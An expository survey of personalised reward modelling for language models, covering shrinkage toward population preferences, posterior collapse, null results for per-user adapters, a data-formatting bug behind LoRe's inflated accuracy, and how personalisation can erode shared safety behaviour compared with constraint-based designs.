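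Other methods train the language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) learns a small model of each user jointly with the policy. In this kind of training, a developer can mix two losses:

a × (loss with the user's own part) + (1 − a) × (loss with a blank user)

The second loss trains the shared network to predict choices without knowing who made them, so each user's part only has to explain what the shared network doesn't predict. This sets the default but doesn't limit how far a user's model can move from it, because the user's part appears only in the first loss and can grow large unless a penalty keeps it small.

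In variational preference learning, the pull comes from the prior, a fixed bell curve centred on zero. The encoder gives each number in the user variable z_u a mean μ and a variance s², and training adds a multiple of

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

With s² at 1, this is again a squared penalty on the distance from the centre.

### When everyone gets the same model

This penalty vanishes if the encoder outputs a mean of zero and a variance of one for every user. z_u then carries no information about the user, and the reward network's output stops depending on it. The system still assigns each user a z_u, but everyone gets the same reward model. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

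Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simulated users who each cared about one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. They found that none of the numbers in the user variable, z_u, varied across users at any of three penalty strengths spanning a hundredfold range. With the smaller of their two language models, accuracy was 57.0 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for an ordinary reward model with no user variable.

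Weakening the pull did not reliably help. With only two kinds of user, z_u collapsed at the lowest penalty but stayed active at ten times that strength. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder compresses noisy choices between long texts poorly, so the reward network learns not to use z_u. The network can also predict many choices from the text of the answers alone. Even in the runs where about 90 percent of the numbers in z_u varied, accuracy was within about 0.1 points of the ordinary model's.

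Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, invents an opposite for each user. For Maya, who usually picks the cautious answer, they swap "chosen" and "rejected" in every comparison. In a model that had not collapsed, the encoder gave the opposite user roughly the negative of the original mean and the same variance. Kim and Kim made this pattern a training target by adding a loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

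Here μ is the user's list of means, ℓ is the list of log-variances, and η sets the balance between the two terms. The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An encoder that ignores the labels gives Maya and her opposite the same output, so it cannot bring the first term to zero.

The full method also lets the distribution of z_u be more complicated than a bell curve, and adjusts how much z_u affects the reward according to the strength of its signal. With these changes, z_u did not collapse in any setting, and accuracy with four kinds of user rose to 61.6 percent. Computing time increased by less than 2 percent.

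The swap loss ensures that z_u depends on a user's choices, but not that it distinguishes one real person from another. Maya's opposite prefers false answers to true ones as well as bold answers to cautious ones, so z_u can also satisfy the loss by encoding preferences that everyone shares. Tests on simulated users with sharply different priorities don't show how much this matters.

Collapse is a particular risk when each user has little data. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study systems in which comparisons stay on users' own devices. Each device has so few examples that the penalty for departing from the fixed bell curve outweighs the fit to the user's data. Koo, Kim and colleagues replace the bell curve with a mixture of other users' estimates, and each device learns which of those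 users to weight most, so a user's estimate is pulled toward people with similar preferences instead of toward everyone.

### Unusual users and noisy records

The choice of ω minimises the average error, so it can serve users with unusual preferences poorly. Suppose the average weight on caution is 0.5 and Tom's true weight is −2.2, because he rejects the cautious answer nine times in ten. Even if the estimate from his own comparisons is exactly right from the start, the blend with τ² = 0.25 gives him a weight of −0.04 (near indifference) after five comparisons, −0.85 after 20 and −1.75 after 100.

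Shrinkage gives a user a lower expected error than her own estimate only when d² is less than 2τ² + V, where d is the distance between her true weight and the average. After 20 comparisons, d must be below about 0.87. Tom's is 2.7, so shrinkage raises his expected error. He is vulnerable to this because people like him are rare. If one user in a hundred is as far from the average as he is, this adds only about 0.07 to τ², so the other 99 largely determine how strongly his estimate is pulled toward the average. If 30 in a hundred were like him, τ² would exceed 1.5 and the pull would be much weaker.

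A developer could better preserve Tom's real preference by making τ² ten times larger. After five comparisons, his estimated weight would be −1.43, much closer to the truth. However, the change would also give many other users preferences they don't have. The error for a user drawn at random would rise from 0.20 to 0.53, about twice the error from using the population average alone.

Compared with the population line, PEBS helped 71.9 percent of PRISM raters and hurt 28.1 percent. The raters it hurt are more likely to be near-average ones whose few ratings moved their lines in the wrong direction, since a rater far from the average should usually gain from even a partial move toward her own scores. Raj instead presents the result as a trade-off that affects unusual raters. The downside of the pull itself appears in the comparison with unshrunk lines, where about 23 percent of raters did no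 better with shrinkage.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, used shoppers' yogurt purchases to compare standard shrinkage, which assumes that tastes follow a bell curve, with a pretrained model that doesn't. The pretrained model had its largest advantage for shoppers with 10 to 40 purchases, which Liu and Zhang attribute to shrinkage distorting the estimates for atypical shoppers. Presumably, neither method could tell who was atypical from fewer purchases, and with more, a shopper's own record would outweigh the pull toward the population.

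Pulling a user's model toward a smaller group rather than the whole population could reduce the distortion, if the developer can find the right groups. Demographic groups look unpromising. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency in PRISM, and the only clear link was between gender and the offset, with gender explaining less than 2 percent of the variation. *P-GenRM* (2026) instead clusters users' inferred preferences into prototypes, which help the system score answers for new users with little feedback. In Raj's tests on conversations left out of the fitting, *P-GenRM* cut the error by 8.13 percent and PEBS cut it by 5.88 percent.

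### One strength for taste and safety

Suppose users differ widely about brevity (τ² = 1) but little about whether answers on medicine doses should carry warnings (τ² = 0.04). A user has made 20 comparisons on each, so V is 0.25 for both. The best ω is 0.80 for brevity and 0.14 for dose warnings. A developer who wants a single ω might calculate it from the average of the two τ² values, which gives 0.68.

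| Strength of the pull | Error on brevity | Error on dose warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ω for each | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| ω = 0.68 for both | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| ω = 0.14 for both | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Population average only | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The compromise barely affects the error on brevity, but its error on dose warnings is about three times what it would be if the model ignored the user's choices. A pull strong enough for dose warnings nearly quadruples the error on brevity. In this example, no single strength works well for both, even when the only goal is to predict the user's choices.

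Liu and Zhang generalise the rule by replacing the single number ω with a matrix, so the strength of the pull can differ between preferences. It depends on how much users vary in each direction of preference and how much evidence the user has supplied there. The matrix also lets evidence about one preference change the estimate of another. Suppose liking short answers and liking dose warnings have a correlation of −0.5 across users, and one user's 20 comparisons concern only brevity. If her estimate for brevity is two points above average, her weight on dose warnings would fall by 0.16, which is most of a standard deviation.

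Separate strengths solve the prediction problem, but a safeguard may need to hold even for people who would choose to remove it. Users may also disagree about safety more than the example assumes. When Raj tested PEBS on 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were, personal lines cut the error by 9.66 percent, slightly more than in PRISM. Some of this reduction reflects how people use a rating scale, and the test did not compare taste and safety in the same people. Still, the result suggests that τ² for safety need not be small, and where it is large, the rule lets users diverge further.

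The pull toward the population also weakens as the user makes more comparisons. Even with a τ² of 0.04, ω reaches 0.5 after 125 comparisons and 0.9 after 1,125, so a user who keeps rejecting warnings eventually gets a model that penalises warnings. This is the right result for matters of taste, but when a safeguard protects other people, stronger evidence that one user dislikes it is not a reason to remove it.

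Pulling a user's model toward like-minded people can further weaken a safeguard. In experiments by Koo and colleagues, some users favour helpful answers and others favour harmless ones. Their method pulls the model of a user who puts helpfulness first mainly toward others who do the same, so the pull no longer keeps her model close to the population's view of harm.

To apply a safeguard to everyone, a developer therefore has to fix the relevant weights for all users, as Barreto and colleagues suggest. This means setting ω to zero whatever the estimated variances are. It works only if no scoring function combines the safeguard with a matter of taste such as length.

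## Whether per-user adapters capture individual preferences

A per-user adapter captures something about a person if it predicts her new choices better than both the population model and an adapter fitted to someone else. The second comparison is needed because the extra training may improve predictions for everyone. Adapters pass these tests easily when researchers simulate users who disagree sharply, but the most careful tests on real people choosing between texts have found almost no gain.

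### How much the users disagree

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including a population model, a separate reward model for each user and variational preference learning. They used three datasets. Only TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, records human choices, and the team kept only the data from the five most prolific annotators. P-SOUPS simulates users with opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users.

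| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 human | 8 reward models |
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often each user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

Where users disagreed strongly, the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36 percent. The best method, which trains one network for everyone and a learned summary of each user, beat separate models for each user by up to 6 percent. On TL;DR, almost every method did about as well as the population model. The exception, a 7-billion-parameter language model that was given three of the user's past comparisons in its prompt, did little better than guessing on all three datasets.

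A person with unusual preferences may gain a lot from personalisation even when the average gain is small. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The population model failed to capture this user's preferences, the method with the best average captured them only in part, and a separate model succeeded.

Personalisation can add little accuracy on the TL;DR dataset because its annotators mostly agree. A perfect predictor of each annotator's choices would be at most 13 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the majority's choice, and annotators' inconsistency lowers that limit further.

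### The ceiling set by inconsistent choices

If a user sometimes chooses differently when she sees the same pair again, no model can predict all her choices. Dong and colleagues assume that the highest possible accuracy is no more than 90 percent, which would leave three to nine points of room for improvement on TL;DR. They take the figure from survey research, where a reliability coefficient between 0.7 and 0.9 is considered desirable. That coefficient doesn't measure the share of choices a model could predict, so 90 percent is a rough guess.

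Asking people the same questions twice gives a better estimate. In the ten-person retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68 percent of their choices, which implies a ceiling of about 80 percent if they were equally decisive about every pair. But they may instead have firm views on 36 percent of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They would still repeat 36 + 32 = 68 percent of their choices, yet no model could predict more than 68 percent of them. In general, if people repeat a share a of their choices, the ceiling lies between a and

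½ (1 + √(2a − 1))

Inconsistency in users' choices also shrinks the measured benefit of a good adapter. Suppose a user's favourite differs from the population model's on a share q of pairs, and she picks her favourite with probability p. A perfect personal model then gains q(2p − 1) in accuracy over the population model. If q is 0.2, the gain is 16 percentage points when p is 0.9 and 6 when p is 0.65. A test on real people can therefore find a small gain even when their underlying preferences differ quite a lot.

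### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed a method, Reward Basis Decomposition, that measures what the personal part of a reward model contributes. It uses the formula for a shared basis but splits each user's weights in two:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. Both can be positive or negative. Training fits the basis V, the shared weights and all the deviations together. The change in accuracy when every δ_u is set to zero after training measures how much the deviations contributed.

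The main test used the 200 Community Alignment users with long records. Eldagla and colleagues put all pairs from the same conversation turn in either the training set or the test set, so the same answers could not appear in both. The full model correctly predicted about 67 percent of held-out choices, compared with 64 percent for the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings, used without further fitting.

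All of that improvement came from the shared part. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points (± 0.19). The result held with 1 to 20 basis functions.

Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty from 16 down to zero, but the deviations never helped, so a penalty heavy enough to suppress them doesn't easily explain the result. Neither does a shortage of data, which limits most personalisation, because the deviations also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

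With a single basis function, a user with a negative total weight prefers the opposite of what the population prefers, like the thirty users in the first section's example. Only 13 of 1,000 fits gave a negative total weight.

A second test covered new users. The team trained the model on data from 140 people, then froze the shared part and fitted only the deviations for the other 60.

| Comparisons from the new user | Population part only | With her own deviation | Change, in points |
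|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss at five comparisons is no larger than its variation across the three runs, so it is weak evidence that adaptation does harm. But adaptation didn't help at any of the four sizes.

The team also predicted each person's choices using the reward fitted to another person chosen at random. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, this worked about as well as using the person's own reward, so what the personal fits had learned was not specific to the person.

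### What the null result rules out

Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in the data and tried to recover them, because a method that could never detect individual preferences would also give a null result.

The researchers first invented 60 users, each of whom liked some qualities of a text and disliked others. A language model wrote 20 answers to each of 60 prompts, and every user judged pairs from this same pool. If each user had instead judged answers written for her, a single reward could have scored well just by detecting which answers matched the user they were written for. In one run, the best single reward predicted 52 percent of the choices, while a reward fitted to the individual user predicted 91 percent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward beat another user's by 40 percentage points, compared with about zero for real people.

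In the other check, they altered PRISM's real data. They chose one direction in the embeddings, removed users' existing preferences along it, and then made half the users prefer one end and the other half prefer the opposite end.

With only 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. Personal rewards predicted 88 percent of the choices, compared with 57 percent for a single reward for everyone.

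These checks show that the method finds strong individual preferences even in records as short as PRISM's, which makes the null result informative. They are weaker evidence that it would find mild ones, because even the weakest planted preference was half as long as a typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their component along any one direction would be about a sixty-fourth of their length. A real preference could be far weaker than the weakest planted one and still matter to the person who has it.

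Eldagla and colleagues do not claim that individual preferences are absent. They tested two datasets and took every embedding from one pretrained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. It was trained on pooled preferences, so its embeddings may leave out qualities on which people differ. The personal part is also linear, with the same weights for every prompt. Even among the invented users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

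A shortage of varied answers is a less convincing explanation for the Community Alignment results than for the PRISM results, because Community Alignment was deliberately designed to include varied answers. But an adapter can use people's disagreements about those answers only if some pattern in a user's past choices recurs in her new ones.

### A formatting error behind a 98 percent score

LoRe had seemed to give the opposite result. Bose and colleagues reported that it predicted people's preferences more accurately than earlier methods and adapted well to new users. Eldagla and colleagues ran its released code and found a fault in how it prepared the data.

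The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. The held-out data had the same marks, so the usual test on it did not expose the problem. Correcting the fault reduced accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, the same accuracy as the pretrained reward model without personalisation.

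The code also took the wrong part of the pretrained model as its reference reward, so the baseline was wrong. Eldagla and colleagues report that they traced the inflated accuracy to the data preparation through private correspondence with the LoRe team. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) separately note in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that the released code does not reproduce LoRe's PRISM results, and they also blame the data preparation.

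A model can predict 98 percent of people's choices only if they almost never contradict themselves. PRISM's participants gave noticeably different scores to about a fifth of near-identical exchanges, which could have served as a warning about accuracy that high.

The error does not affect LoRe's mathematics, but the corrected method also did poorly on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5 percent of the training choices but only 61 percent of the held-out ones, three points below the pretrained reward model. It nearly matched that model with one basis function and fell further behind as more were added. It overfitted the training data, a problem that the penalties in Reward Basis Decomposition largely prevent.

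### Other tests on real and simulated choices

The work of Rezk and colleagues is the closest to an independent replication. They trained several published methods and population models on the same data, then tested them on new users. On PRISM they used only the real choices, without the simulated judgements that Shenfeld and colleagues added to fit their reward factorisation. Their TL;DR test had 31 new users with 100 comparisons each. One method, PAL, gives each user an ideal point and scores an answer by how close it is to that point.

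| Method | Accuracy on TL;DR | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | 73.7% | 64.5% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.3% |
| Reward factorisation | 65.3% | 62.7% |

On PRISM, the population model beat every personalised method. The PRISM figures in the table come from all the test comparisons, but Rezk and colleagues emphasise a smaller test with one comparison for each of 139 people. In that test, the population model scored 77.9 percent and the best personalised method 74.3 percent. Chance could move a score on 139 comparisons by about seven points, so the larger test is more reliable. Both tests used a small reward model with half a billion parameters, and a larger one might have detected subtler preferences.

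Dong and colleagues found almost no room for personalisation on TL;DR. The gains on TL;DR reported here may differ from that result because users in the two tests disagreed about different things. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their version as "binary stylistic preferences", which suggests that users fell into two camps. Sorting people into two camps is much easier than learning each person's own mixture of tastes.

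Bai and colleagues also found positive evidence from real people, though for images rather than text. Personal weights predicted people's choices between generated images almost eight percentage points better than shared weights did. Visual tastes may be more consistent across prompts than tastes in text, and each user had 50 test comparisons, which makes a real difference easier to detect. The result suggests that per-user weights can work, and that the failures on PRISM and Community Alignment reflect something about those texts, their embeddings or the methods.

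### Different scores with the same ranking

PEBS improved predictions of PRISM ratings by learning how each rater uses the scale. This left the ranking of answers unchanged, so the improvement is not evidence against the null result.

Reward Basis Decomposition uses raters' choices between answers, so a rater's tendency to give high or low scores doesn't affect it. A rater who uses a wider range of scores could have larger reward gaps between answers, and the deviation δ_u could represent this by increasing her weights. But accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so it would not reflect this improvement.

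The two findings are compatible because PRISM's raters differ measurably in how they use a scale, while researchers have not reliably found differences in how those raters rank answers.

### How varied the users must be

Adapters can also fail because the training data contain too few kinds of people. If all the training users feel the same way about caution, a model is unlikely to learn from their choices to separate caution from other qualities. If it doesn't, no choice of weights will describe someone like Tom, who dislikes caution.

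Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, sets out a condition for how varied the users must be. It concerns regret, which is the reward a user loses when the system recommends its top-ranked answer instead of the one she would like best. Suppose the learned scoring functions are wrong by g(x, y) for a particular answer. The condition considers errors that would lead to worse recommendations even when the users' weights are nearly right, and requires that for all of them the average of

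g(x, y)ᵀ G g(x, y), where G is the average of w_u w_uᵀ over users

stays above some positive number. Multiplied out, this is the average of (w_uᵀ g)², the squared change that the error makes to users' rewards. Every harmful error must therefore noticeably change the rewards of at least some users, so that their choices can expose it.

Maya's weights on brevity and caution were 0.85 and 2.2, and Tom's were 0.85 and −2.2. If the model overstates an answer's brevity by 2.2 and understates its caution by 0.85, Maya's reward changes by 0.85 × 2.2 − 2.2 × 0.85 = 0, so the mistake can never be detected from her choices. Tom's reward changes by 3.74, so it would quickly show up in his. Kang proves that the condition holds whenever the users' weights span every direction of the basis. A basis of ten functions therefore needs at least ten users with linearly independent weights.

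If the condition holds, a simple learner that repeatedly fits the data and recommends what looks best keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, then by Kang's theorem the regret of a broad class of learners grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proofs assume that the reward formula is exactly right, the set of users is fixed, and each user's best answer beats the runner-up by a clear margin.

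For users already in the data, diversity may matter less than the theorem suggests. An error that changes none of their rewards cannot give them worse answers, and the assumptions about margins and a fixed set of users may already guarantee diversity. Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset does not list diversity among its assumptions. Diversity matters more for users who join later. If Maya were the only training user, the error above would not affect her recommendations, but it would give Tom bad ones when he joined.

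The theorem also does not guarantee that a few dozen comparisons are enough. Kang tested it only in simulation, with ten users and ten basis functions. Regret levelled off within the first 200,000 comparisons, or 20,000 per user, whereas the median PRISM participant supplied 19. The theorem does suggest a possible explanation for the null results: the annotators' preferences about the qualities that varied between answers may have been too similar for the basis to learn what would distinguish an unusual person.

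### From better predictions to better answers

An accurate adapter is useful only if it improves the answers a person receives. Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding to test whether adapters do this. They first measured "policy accuracy", the share of held-out comparisons in which a score combining the language model's own probabilities with the reward ranks the user's preferred answer higher.

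Reward accuracy was a poor guide to policy accuracy. The rank correlation between them, Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of methods ranked in the same order by both measures, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. At a τ of 0.08, the method with better reward accuracy also has better policy accuracy in only about 54 percent of pairs.

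On TL;DR, a method with a small separate network for each user had a reward accuracy of 76.8 percent but a policy accuracy of 50 to 55 percent. The language model alone scored 62 to 65 percent, so the reward made its rankings worse. LoRe did much better, scoring within two points of 81 percent on both measures. Policy accuracy may be low partly because most reward models learn from finished answers, while decoding requires them to score unfinished ones. However, a population model built to score one token at a time did not solve the problem.

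Ranking existing answers is still different from writing good ones, so Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. A language model writes a title, and the benchmark measures its overlap in words with the author's own, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results for the largest language model, with 7 billion parameters, were:

| Method | Reward accuracy | Word overlap with the author's title |
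|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or reward | – | 45.5 |
| Population reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Author's most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of almost 20 points in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles. Showing the language model relevant examples of the author's preferences worked best, but only in models with at least 3 billion parameters. Some of the gain may come from seeing what academic titles look like, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no comparison with examples from other researchers.

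Pref-LaMP is also a narrow test of personal taste. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar topic, so a population model can do well by matching titles to abstracts. That may be why it reached 85 percent and left adapters little to add.

Rezk and colleagues also show that the common practice of scoring text with the same reward model that guided its writing can hide the problem. By this measure, the population reward model improved 99.9 percent of the titles, although their overlap with the authors' titles rose by only half a point. Judgements by users, like those Shenfeld and colleagues collected from volunteers, avoid this circularity.

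In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to isolate personal preference by constructing pairs of answers. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by criteria for what that user wanted to know. For each question, a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer that meets the criteria and one that avoids them. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on the criteria and the second kind about 1.5.

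Gemini-3-Flash itself had the highest accuracy of any reward model in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94 percent. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. But the models saw nothing about the user in this test, so a score above 50 percent cannot come from knowing her preferences. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal criteria partly overlap with what most people want. The answers that avoided the criteria were also somewhat less helpful generally, with helpfulness scores of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the other answers.

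Models fine-tuned for personalisation did worse on the benchmark than the best general ones. Variational preference learning, for example, scored between 58 and 67 percent. But the benchmark has one question per user, so it cannot test an adapter that needs a record of the user's comparisons.

Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark predicts which reward models will produce better answers. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the policy. Both correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but they come from only six reward models. With so few, a correlation below about 0.89 is hard to distinguish from chance.

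They also tried adding information about the user. Putting her past questions directly into the reward model's input lowered accuracy. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria made up for the drop and often improved on the original score. Accuracy was close to perfect in an oracle test, which presumably supplied the true criteria. Reward models may therefore be able to apply a person's stated wishes but have much more trouble inferring them from her past behaviour.

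## What personalisation does to shared safety behaviour

Most people's comparisons concern ordinary requests, such as recipes or summaries, and contain nothing about how an assistant should answer someone who wants help with a crime. Fitting a reward model to those comparisons can still change how it scores answers to requests for help with a crime, because it uses the same parameters to score answers to both kinds of request. Dong and colleagues call the resulting loss of safety or general ability the personalisation tax.

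### How harmless comparisons can weaken a safeguard

Suppose a reward model scores answers partly on detail, measured from 0 to 1. Someone asks how to break into a house. A refusal scores 0.1 for detail and a full set of instructions scores 0.9, but the population model also penalises dangerous answers, so the refusal's total score is 2 points higher. Lena, who likes detailed answers, then compares some recipes and travel plans, and fitting the model to her choices raises its weight on detail by 3. This changes the refusal's lead by 3 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −2.4, so her model now scores the instructions 0.4 points higher than the refusal. Testing her model on her other recipe choices would show an improvement but would not reveal this reversal.

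More generally, a training step on one comparison moves the weights by η(1 − p)d. Here d is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers, p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice, and η is the step size. If s is the difference in features between a safe answer and an unsafe one, the safe answer's lead changes by

η(1 − p) dᵀs

The lead shrinks whenever dᵀs is negative. The population's data include comparisons about safety, which restore the lead. One user's record may include none, in which case nothing in it does.

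If the basis is frozen, as in LoRe, personalisation can affect shared safety behaviour only through the user's weights. Methods that adjust the network itself for each user can also change the features, so the model may become worse at telling a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

### RewardBench scores before and after

Dong and colleagues measured how much personalisation worsens a reward model's performance on RewardBench, a set of paired answers covering chat, reasoning and safety, with one answer in each pair agreed to be better. They took an existing reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned a separate copy for each user, and compared the copies' scores with the original's.

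On the two simulated datasets, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the personalised copies predicted users' choices much better than the original model did, but lost up to 20 percent on safety and reasoning. On TL;DR, where the choices come from people, neither prediction nor performance on safety and reasoning changed much. Overwriting would produce this pattern, since the TL;DR annotators mostly agree with one another and the model had little to change. However, the experiment did not test whether overwriting caused the losses. Personal-LLM's simulated users are reward models, so a copy may instead have lost accuracy by imitating one that is inaccurate on safety or reasoning.

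The 20 percent figure is a poor guide to what a typical adapter would lose. Each copy was a whole network, with no shared part and no regularisation toward the population, and the datasets contain thousands of comparisons per user. An adapter with ten weights fitted to 19 comparisons could lose much less. The models are also old. The paper's other experiments use Llama 2, released in 2023, and the reward model in this test comes from a paper published that year.

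*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In its own tests on somewhat newer language models, this effect was inconsistent across datasets and training settings.

### Keeping safety in a separate score

If personal and shared preferences affect the same score, an adapter can favour one at the expense of the other. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their meta reward modelling does not explicitly enforce shared safety constraints. They suggest adding either a penalty during training or a shared safety model that filters answers, but they tested neither.

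A method called Safe RLHF already trains separate models for answer quality and harm. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) describes how developers collect one set of comparisons about which answer is better and another about which is more harmful, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The first set trains a reward model. The harm comparisons and labels train a cost model, whose score rises with harm. For harm, the paper's own method needs only the safe-or-unsafe labels, because harm comparisons are scarce and expensive.

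A developer could personalise the reward model with an adapter for each user and keep one cost model for everyone. The cost model would need its own frozen network, because an adapter that changed a shared network could also change the cost model's output.

### Why a constraint is safer than a weighted sum

The developer still has to combine the personal reward r_u with the shared cost c. One option is to subtract a penalty, and the other is to set a limit:

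Weighted sum: choose the answer y with the highest r_u(y) − λc(y)

Constraint: choose the answer y with the highest r_u(y) among those with c(y) ≤ b

Maya and Tom, from the earlier example, both have a weight of 0.85 on brevity, but their weights on caution are 2.2 and −2.2. An average user would have a weight of zero on caution. All three ask about the dose of a medicine, and the language model writes three answers. The last three columns of the table give each user's reward, minus a penalty of 1 if the answer is unsafe.

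| Answer | Brevity | Caution | Cost | Average user | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose only, omitting a dangerous interaction | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Dose and a one-line warning | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.70 | −0.51 |
| Dose and a full list of warnings | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 2.37 | −2.03 |

The penalty prevents the unsafe answer for the average user, who gets the one-line warning, and for Maya, who gets the full list. Tom still gets the unsafe answer. Before the penalty, it scores 1.36 points higher than his next choice, so any smaller penalty leaves it ranked first.

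Raising the penalty to 2 works if Tom rejects the cautious answer nine times in ten, but it would fail if he rejected it 99 times in 100. His weight on caution would then be −4.6, and the unsafe answer would lead by 2.56 points, which is more than the penalty.

The constraint c(y) ≤ 0.5 rules out the first answer for every user, however large their reward for it. The system still personalises its choice among the safe answers, giving Tom the one-line warning and Maya the full list.

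In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) work out how large a penalty needs to be in general. They consider an agent that takes L steps, with each user's personal reward for a step between −R and R. In the worst case, an unsafe sequence of steps has a total reward of LR and a safe one has −LR. A penalty above 2LR therefore guarantees that every user's total reward is higher for any safe sequence than for any unsafe one. For a single answer, L is 1. Tom's R is 2.2 with his original weights, so a penalty above 4.4 is always enough. With a caution weight of −4.6, the guarantee requires a penalty above 9.2. If personal weights can grow without limit, no fixed penalty is enough for every user. LoRe's constraint on its weights prevents this growth, which would make a fixed penalty more dependable.

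When developers train a policy rather than choose among finished answers, the constraint usually applies to its average cost. Gong and colleagues use a standard technique, the Lagrangian method, which in its basic form maximises

reward − λ(cost − b)

and raises λ while the average cost is above b. Training still uses a weighted sum, but the weight adjusts until the policy meets the limit. In a policy trained for Tom, λ would have to rise further than in one trained for Maya.

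A limit on the average cost still permits some unsafe answers. If an unsafe answer has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, one reply in every hundred can be unsafe, and these replies could all concern the same dangerous subject. Checking every answer is stricter, but it depends on the cost model's accuracy. Suppose the language model writes 40 answers to Tom's question, ten of them unsafe, and the cost model misses 2 percent of unsafe answers. If the misses are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one unsafe answer gets through, and Tom's reward model may well rank it first. Generating more candidates increases the chance of a miss.

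### Learning the safety rule from what users share

Many datasets record which answer people preferred but not whether they thought it was safe. Lin and Brown try to recover a safety rule from such data by assuming that users want different things but all want to avoid the same unsafe actions. They prove that if everyone's aversion to those actions is strong enough and the data are unlimited, a single reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. This gives some support to pulling personal models toward the population model, which contains the shared safety rule.

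However, the population model also contains the majority's tastes. Lin and Brown show that if one group of users supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled model ranks everything exactly as that group does. The share that guarantees this is anything above

(n − 1) / (n + m)

where n is the number of possible courses of action, and m is the smallest number that the group ranks between any two on which users disagree. With ten courses of action and an m of 4, the threshold is 64 percent.

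A developer who adds the pooled reward to a new task's reward therefore adds the majority's preferences along with the safety rule. Lin and Brown tested this with simulated robots, using data in which one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. The robots often broke the safety rule when the pooled reward had a small weight. A large weight made them safe, but they then did well only on tasks that matched the majority's preferences.

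Lin and Brown propose combining behaviours instead of rewards. An encoder like the one in variational preference learning infers a hidden variable from each user's comparisons, and a low-level policy learns to act as that user would prefer. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses which of these behaviours to use at each step, maximising only the new task's reward. If every available behaviour avoids unsafe actions, any combination of them does too.

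In six simulated environments, two versions of the method reduced average safety violations to 2 or 3 percent of those by a robot trained on the task alone. They also kept 92 or 93 percent of the task performance of a method that knew the true safety rule. An equal mix of the two rewards had violations of 5 percent and task performance of 82 percent. In one environment, however, a version of the method broke the rule more often than the equal mix, at 17 percent compared with 10 percent.

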